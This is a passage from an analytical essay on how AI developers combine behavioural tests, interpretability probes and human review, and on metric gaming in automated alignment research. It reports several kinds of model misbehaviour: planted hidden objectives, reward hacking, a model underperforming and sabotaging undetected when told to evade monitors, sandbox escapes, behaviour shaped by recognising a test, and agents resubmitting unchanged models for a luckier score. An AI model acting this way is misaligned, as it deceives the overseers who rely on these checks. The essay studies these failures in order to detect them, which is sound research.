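Students in the project's schools generally had about the same test results and graduation rates as those in the comparison schools. High school reading results were better in Pittsburgh and the charter networks, but maths results in grades 3 to 8 were worse in the charter networks. The comparison probably understates what rating teachers can achieve, because three of the four states introduced their own teacher evaluations during the same years. The schools also never fully carried out the planned changes in training, pay and promotion. Gaming alone therefore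 can't explain the failure, and ratings free of gaming might not have helped students much either.

### How AI training differs from paying people

The multitask model fits AI training surprisingly well. Let a and b be the amounts by which training shifts the averages of two features of a model's answers. Suppose that in the original model's outputs, both features are normally distributed with a variance of 4/3 and have a correlation of −0.5. The smallest KL divergence that produces the shift is then

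(a² + b² + ab)/2,

which is the teacher's cost function. With a KL penalty weight of 1, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 shift both features by 0.33, and raising the first reward to 1 gives shifts of 1 and 0. Features that rarely occur together in the original outputs behave like tasks that compete for a teacher's time. Features that usually occur together behave like complements, so rewarding one improves the other.

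The main difference is that a teacher has limited energy, so no bonus will produce ten times as much work. In AI training, the developer sets the penalty weight, and reducing it from 1 to 0.1 makes every shift in the features ten times as large. Training can also push a feature far below its starting level, whereas a teacher can't put less than zero effort into a task. In the same example, rewards of 1 and 0.4 with a penalty weight of 0.1 raise the first feature by 10.7 and lower the second by 1.3. Neglect that would be tolerable in a school can therefore become much worse under strong optimization, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of omitted attributes.

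One reason to keep bonuses small is that people dislike uncertain pay, but this doesn't apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward. The argument for flat pay still applies, because it holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The closest equivalent to flat pay in AI is to leave a metric out of training and accept the original model's behaviour. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the original model did better on the physicians' criteria than any of the trained ones.

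People also have motives that a pay formula doesn't capture. Altering a record takes little effort, yet inspectors found altered response times in only a third of ambulance trusts. One London hospital drew attention to its own poor transplant results and voluntarily suspended the programme. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers working under targets gradually learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning applies that pressure from the start, because it reinforces a successful exploit just as it reinforces good work.

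The effects of a reward also last longer in a model. Recorded care fell after the NHS stopped paying for it, but a trained model keeps its weights when the reward ends, so its improvements and any exploits it has learned both persist.

Bevan and Hood's proposal for unpredictable checks applies only partly to AI training. Suppose cheating earns one extra point when unnoticed, and a random check catches it one time in ten. The penalty must then exceed nine points to make cheating a loss on average. A much smaller penalty may deter a hospital manager who fears dismissal, but it won't deter a policy trained on average reward. No penalty will deter an exploit that the checks never detect.

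## Do behavioural tests, internal measurements and human judgment check one another?

One kind of check may detect an exploit that another misses. In England, for example, surveys of emergency patients showed that hospital records overstated progress on waiting times. The patients had no stake in the hospitals' ratings, so their errors were unlikely to match the hospitals'. AI developers look for similar cross-checks by combining behavioural tests, measurements of a model's internals, and human review of what it did and wrote.

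### Triangulation in other sciences

Triangulation means answering one question with several methods that have different weaknesses. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* stresses that researchers should choose methods in advance that complement one another. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, on research into the causes of disease, requires at minimum that the methods address the same question and that their main biases be unrelated. Researchers should also state which way they expect each bias to push the result, and ideally some biases should push in opposite directions.

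*Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that triangulation involves looking for studies that might be expected to disagree. A meta-analysis instead pools similar studies to get a more precise estimate. An ensemble of reward models is closer to a meta-analysis.

Two methods with opposite biases are useful because together they can put bounds on the true rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a test that tends to miss misbehaviour finds it in 3% of a model's tasks, while a detector that tends to raise false alarms finds it in 8%. Apart from sampling error, the true rate lies between 3% and 8%. If both had found 5%, the true rate would be about 5%. But if both methods tend to miss misbehaviour and both find 5%, the true rate could be 5% or 50%.

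Psychologists can estimate how much of a score comes from the measurement method. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Scores for the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ (convergent validity). Scores for unrelated traits should not correlate strongly, even when the method is the same (discriminant validity).

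Suppose researchers score many AI models on honesty and on refusing dangerous requests, using both an AI judge and human reviewers. Suppose also that the two traits are unrelated, and that each score gets 30% of its variance from the trait, 50% from the scoring method (such as the judge's preference for polished answers) and 20% from noise.

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Honesty by AI judge, honesty by human reviewers | 0.3 |
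| Honesty by AI judge, refusals by AI judge | 0.5 |
| Honesty by AI judge, refusals by human reviewers | 0 |

The AI judge's honesty score correlates more strongly with its own score for refusing dangerous requests than with the humans' honesty score, so the scores depend more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. A developer who had only the AI judge's scores would see the correlation of 0.5 between them and might conclude that honest models also tend to refuse dangerous requests.

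Correcting for noise doesn't reveal the problem, because the judge's preference for polish is as repeatable as the trait itself and so isn't treated as noise. The usual correction divides the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't noise. Here both reliabilities are 0.8, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.63 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.38.

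The matrix, like other statistics computed only from the scores, can't detect a bias that all the methods share. Such a bias would look like convergent validity. The matrix also needs scores from many models, while a developer deciding whether to release a new model has only one to assess. The developer therefore has to argue about each method's likely biases instead of calculating them.

### What each method can observe

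Behavioural tests put a model in a chosen situation and record what it does. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit that runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Such tests can stage situations that rarely come up in ordinary use, and they don't require anyone to understand how the model works. However, they miss any behaviour that the scenarios don't trigger. When an AI judge scores the results, errors that AI judges share can also affect the scores.

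Internal measurements use activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognize a concept, such as deception, in these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, which people can then try to interpret. These tools can find information that doesn't appear in the model's output. But a probe for deception may also respond when the model is only processing a story about a liar. The features from a sparse autoencoder also have to be interpreted by a person or another model.

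Human reviewers read transcripts of the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. But they can read only a tiny share of the transcripts, and the chain of thought may leave out what led to the action. Training can make such omissions more likely. While training its Mythos and Opus 4.7 models, Anthropic accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, which may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

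In practice, these methods overlap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's internal measurements, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge model scores the findings from 1 to 10. If that judge makes some of the same errors as the one that scores the behavioural tests, the two results can agree and both be wrong.

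Internal evidence can still show what behaviour alone can't. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report published with the model), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it recognized these actions as transgressive. A behavioural test would give the same result for a model that had misunderstood its limits. The difference matters because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would probably do less for a model that already recognizes the limits.

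### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a problem that the researchers had planted in a language model. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach the model about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors that it had only read about. This suggests that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it expected reward models to score highly, rather than just learning to exploit the particular errors it was trained on.

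Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective.

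This is good evidence that behavioural testing alone can miss something that a broader investigation finds. It doesn't show which kind of access mattered most, because the three teams had both the weights and the data. The training data also included documents about the errors the model exploited, which might not exist for a model that picked up a bad objective by accident. Only one team worked in the restricted condition, so its failure could partly reflect the team rather than the restriction.

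*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The models did not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigated them using different sets of tools. It was most successful with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which is a way of improving behavioural testing.

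In the first experiment, teams with access to the model's internals and training data did better, while in the second, asking more varied questions worked best. These somewhat different results are compatible if an AI agent makes poorer use of internal evidence than human specialists do, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

*AuditBench* also suggests that the first experiment was relatively easy. Models that acquired their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Stronger training not to confess made auditing harder still. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often the same agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

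If a developer acts whenever any one method raises an alarm, adding methods leads to more false alarms, as with taking the minimum of several scores. A developer who waits for all the methods to agree will miss many of the bad models.

### How developers combined methods in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The model had the best scores to date on the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

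Opus 5.5 did less well when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This result is consistent with the audit, because a model can stay within its own limits and still help a user who wants to do harm. But it means the best audit score isn't evidence of safety in every respect.

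Outside testers contributed less to the alignment assessment than a list of them might suggest. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release and used five tasks to study whether the model could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Its findings can corroborate Anthropic's view of the model's research abilities, but they don't meet the first requirement of triangulation for alignment because they concern research ability instead.

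A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in response to real incidents. In its system card for Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The earlier estimate had relied on several methods, but the evidence that changed it came from outside the planned assessment.

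OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorized scope, but that its chain of thought was less useful for monitoring. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. However, it had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

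A loss of monitorability can make behavioural results look better than they are. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's violations and 40% of another's, the second model will get half as many flags for the same number of violations. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, so they don't show that this happened in the simulation. Even so, they are evidence that a lower number of flags needs support from a method that doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

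OpenAI released Astra although the evidence conflicted. It gave more weight to the results without such instructions, in which Astra committed fewer violations than Sol, and it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever customers use the model with tools. It also called for auditing techniques that examine more than the chain of thought. The decision to release Astra did not establish how much of the improvement was real.

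Neither company used a formula to combine these results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that such risk ratings "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". He says the decisions are usually good, and he tentatively agrees with the rating of misalignment risk as low. People using their judgment can consider evidence that a fixed rule wouldn't cover. But without a rule stated in advance, outsiders can't tell which combination of results would have led to a different rating.

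### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a source of error shared by behavioural tests and human review, because a model that behaves well for this reason produces both good test results and harmless transcripts. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model's reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

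Some of this awareness never appears in the reasoning, and remarks about tests can also be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. Internal measurements showed that in about 29% of transcripts, the model considered the possibility of a test without mentioning it. Here the internal evidence helped correct the impression left by the text.

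Anthropic later began to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Its judge scores a transcript 6 or higher if the internal evidence connects that suspicion to a concrete choice. The table compares these scores, as reported by cheema, with escape rates from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. The escape rates come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

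| Model | Audit transcripts where suspicion of a test shaped a choice | Scenarios where the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Awareness doesn't seem to explain most of the drop in escapes. Suspicion affected Opus 5.5's choices about as often as Mythos 5.1's, yet Opus 5.5 escaped the sandbox less than one sixth as often. However, the two columns come from different tests, and awareness may have followed a different pattern in the sandbox scenarios. The similar escape rates for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 might have escaped more often if it had been less suspicious.

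The choice that suspicion shaped could be harmless, so the 43% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 would otherwise have misbehaved. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges that the awareness makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How much a shared failure costs

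Suppose a developer assesses models with a behavioural test, a review of transcripts and an internal probe, and each misses 20% of bad models. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad models get past all three.

Now suppose that 10% of bad models recognize the test and behave well during it. For these models, the behavioural test and the transcript review each miss 90%, while the probe misses 30%. For the other bad models, the rates stay at 20%. If the misses are independent within each group, the share that gets past all three methods is

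0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0072 + 0.0243 = 0.0315,

or about 3.2%, four times the original figure. The models that recognize the test make up a tenth of the bad models but 77% of those that all three methods miss.

Across both groups, the test and the review each miss 27% of bad models and the probe misses 21%. Multiplying these average rates gives 1.5%, less than half the actual share of bad models that all three methods miss. The table shows how the result changes with a fourth method or with more models that recognize the test.

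| Situation | Bad models that every method misses |
|---|---|
| Three methods, no model recognizes the test | 0.8% |
| Three methods, 10% recognize it | 3.2% |
| The same, plus a second behavioural test | 2.3% |
| The same, plus a second probe with independent errors | 0.9% |
| Three methods, 50% recognize it | 12.6% |

A second behavioural test helps much less than a second probe, even though each misses 20% of ordinary bad models. The calculation probably overstates how much the second probe helps, because two probes that read the same activations could easily make the same errors. It also assumes that a probe can detect a bad model while the model is behaving well, which is harder than detecting a violation in progress.

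### Testing the effect of awareness

Internal measurements are most useful here when researchers use them to change the behavioural test. In one assessment, Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being evaluated and reran the tests, and the model behaved more deceptively. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 2% to 5% under suppression. The original test probably gave too favourable a picture, but suppression might also damage the model's judgment in general, so researchers also need to suppress an unrelated representation by the same amount for comparison. If misbehaviour rises to 5% then too, the loss of evaluation awareness isn't the likely cause.

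Anthropic also looks at behaviour outside tests, by monitoring models during training and reviewing internal transcripts, according to Help Net Security. A model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, but ordinary work rarely offers an opportunity for serious misbehaviour. Tests and transcripts of real use therefore both tend to understate what the model might do in a rare, high-stakes situation, though for different reasons. If both indicate that the risk is low, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

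A method that tends to exaggerate the risk would be a better complement. The weakened sandbox comes close, because most of its scenarios leave a model with no legitimate way to succeed. If the model did not suspect it was being tested, an escape rate of 3.1% would probably overstate the rate in ordinary use, which would be reassuring. But that suspicion may lower the measured rate, so the net direction of the bias is unknown. Repeating the scenarios with evaluation awareness suppressed would help show whether the rate stays low.

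## How should a set of metrics be built when AI systems do the research?

When AI agents run alignment experiments, keeping the highest-scoring method is a form of best-of-n selection. Agents can run in parallel for days, so they score far more candidates on each metric than human researchers would. A panel of judges offsets part of this increase. The nine-judge panel described earlier was worth about 2.2 independent judges. If errors are light-tailed, the bound on how much the top score overstates quality is the same for such a panel after 10,000 experiments as for one judge after about 66, because 10,000^(1/2.2) ≈ 66.

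This figure is probably optimistic. Agents read earlier results and build on whatever scored well, so later candidates tend to cluster around the judges' errors. The bound doesn't account for this. The agents may also run on the same base model as the judges, so even their first proposals may contain errors that the judges share.

Both problems can arise even if the AI doesn't sabotage research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, because much of the work is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Failures that already have benchmarks are easier to deal with.

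### What automated researchers achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner gave groups of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure, such as deception, in a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried each training method for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and shared the results on a leaderboard.

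Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved half of the possible improvement on three benchmarks and none on the fourth scored zero. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly lowered general knowledge, maths or instruction-following.

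The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and they didn't know that another benchmark had been held out for each failure. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents had optimized for. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a new setting where it used tools. For power seeking, it was only a new set of games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimized for.

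Yueh-Han and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with Petri, a tool that stages conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held for models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both staged and graded the conversations, so the model used for the final check came from the same developer as the agents.

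The comparison with human researchers used 30 ideas and covered only seven of the ten failures. For the other three, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents overtook the best human idea for each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours, but they revised their ideas after every experiment, while the human researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the top score would be too high by about 2.6 standard errors. Yueh-Han and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

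### Optimizing one benchmark or several

The same study contains some of the most direct evidence for using several metrics. When one group of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method achieved −11.9% and 2.0% on the two other benchmarks from the full experiment.

In a larger test on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), three groups each optimized a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods produced almost no change on average on three benchmarks they hadn't seen. These tests don't show how many benchmarks are enough, because the researchers didn't vary the number while holding everything else constant.

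Even the full set of metrics missed a decline in instruction-following. Scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the changes were random, all ten would fall together about once in 1,000 times. These methods passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. An optimizer can therefore sacrifice a loosely checked quality, up to the limit of what the check can detect.

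### Can the metric pick the better method?

Yueh-Han and colleagues also audited methods with different ranks on two of the leaderboards. The table gives the Petri scores, from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

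The benchmarks distinguished bad methods from decent ones, but the top-scoring methods helped little more than those in the middle. The small models may have had little room left to improve, or the benchmarks may not measure what separates a good method from an excellent one. The study tested only four methods per failure, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A developer who plans to select by a score should therefore test how well it selects, because a score can agree with a trusted measure overall and still select poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. These scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have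 achieved.

Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score about two thirds of the time. In automated research, a benchmark could similarly agree with a trusted measure across many models but fail to rank methods for improving one of them.

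Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 easy pairs inflated the results. The gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four answers. The number of comparisons also grows quickly if the judge compares every pair, from 6 for four candidates to 11,175 for 150. Landesberg studied a single round of selection with a fixed judge, so the judge could do worse once agents have optimized against it.

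### Testing evaluators on optimized outputs

Developers should measure how often judges make the same error on optimized outputs. Rentschler and Roberts used four evaluators from different sources, but late in training most of the four accepted the same wrong solutions.

Auditing optimized outputs can also reduce the sample size needed, because a shared error that is rare in ordinary outputs may be common in optimized ones. If the error affects one optimized output in ten, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one case. Most of the work is getting a trustworthy label for each output in the sample. Developers also need a new sample when the agents find a new kind of method, because the old sample provides little evidence about the new method's errors.

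A stress test can check for scoring errors without relabelling everything. It changes only features that shouldn't affect the score, such as headings or confident phrasing, and keeps the content the same. Suppose training raises a model's average score from 6 to 9, and removing headings and confident phrases lowers it to 7 but doesn't change the original model's score. Then about two of the three points gained came from presentation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used similar edits to find a flaw in its medical rubrics before any training.

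A stress test requires someone to list the suspicious features and confirm that the edits preserve the content. It can't detect a factual error that all the judges accept, or a trick that isn't on the list.

There is little reliable evidence on how often stress tests catch reward hacking. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that six automated detectors together found 81.7% of reward-hacking episodes in games and simulations, and that 78.4% of their alarms were correct. A later version of the paper gives the same two figures for a stress test, although the original method didn't include one. Some of the original detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which developers usually can't observe.

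### Randomizing which criteria count

A fixed set of criteria gives an optimizer a stable target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. During training, GPT-4o-mini graded all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold evaluator on separate benchmarks.

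Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions reached its highest gold score around step 240. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, eventually to 72%. The table gives the gold scores for the medical and science runs, where "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
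|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. It also narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores late in training, from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse late score than dropping none. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

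A calculation in the paper suggests why the protection is partial. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, and two answers each lead the rest by 6 points. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of six. After dropout, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward, but not a smaller one on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

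Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the gold score at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Dropout's main advantage is that it needs no extra calls to a judge. Stopping the science run at its peak would have given a better result (67.5) than continuing with dropout (57.4), but finding the peak requires a gold evaluator, which in this study cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

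Developers could try the same idea on research agents by ranking each round of methods on a random subset of benchmarks. Every method in a round would need the same subset, or some could rank higher just because they drew easier benchmarks. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments don't test this, and agents that remember earlier rounds could gradually learn to exploit the whole set of benchmarks.

### Which metrics should stay out of training?

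Besides randomization, Manheim discusses three strategies for making metrics harder to game: using diverse metrics, keeping them secret, and specifying them only after the work is done. The automated-research experiment used versions of all three, with several benchmarks for each failure, a hidden one, and audits that tested the finished models on newly created scenarios. But outsiders can't check a secret metric, and whoever specifies a metric late can pick one that favours the result they want.

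People disagree about whether a diverse mix of alignment metrics should also be used in training. Some argue that it should, because an optimizer may sacrifice whatever the training metrics don't measure, and because methods optimized for one benchmark transferred poorly. Others object that a metric becomes less informative once a model has trained on it.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. Suppose 20% of a developer's candidate models are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 69% chance of being safe. After the developer trains on the test, the test passes every safe model and 80% of unsafe ones. If training has also raised the share of safe models to 70%, a model that passes has a 74% chance of being safe, so training on the test helped. If the share has risen only to 50%, the chance is 56%, and the developer would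 have done better to keep the test for selection.

The developer can't distinguish these two cases using the test alone, because 94% of models pass in the first and 90% in the second. A second test that still had the original error rates would pass 66% of models in the first case and 50% in the second. If the developer optimizes every available metric, the models may well be better, but nobody can tell by how much.

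Yueh-Han and colleagues came close to this situation in a later experiment. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri audits as the score to optimize. The resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit could no longer serve as an independent check.

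A reasonable compromise is to optimize several different metrics and keep at least one evaluator of another kind, such as expert review or an internal measurement, out of the optimization. The developer loses a useful training signal but gains evidence about whether the other metrics still work. That evidence weakens as the developer uses held-out scores to choose methods, because this favours methods that the held-out evaluator overrates.

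An evaluator can become less accurate even when it is kept out of training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments, with one model in one environment, in which training against one monitor made another less accurate. Developers therefore need to check the held-out evaluator against trusted labels both before and after training.

### Limiting the search

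Running fewer experiments is the simplest protection, but how much it helps depends on how common large errors are. Cutting a search from 150 methods to 15 lowers the bound for light-tailed errors by only 26%. If errors larger than t occur with probability t⁻², the same cut lowers the typical largest error by about 68%.

Stopping early also loses more progress in some runs than in others. In two week-long runs, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in larger models. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 18.25 on the third day and was still rising on the last day, when it reached 21.61.

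A limit on experiments also has to include repeated attempts. Yueh-Han and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from their main experiments, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Averaging four evaluations of each method would halve the random noise in the scores but require four times as much evaluation. Evaluating only the winner again on fresh test cases takes less work and removes the luck from its reported score, but leaves any consistent error in the metric.
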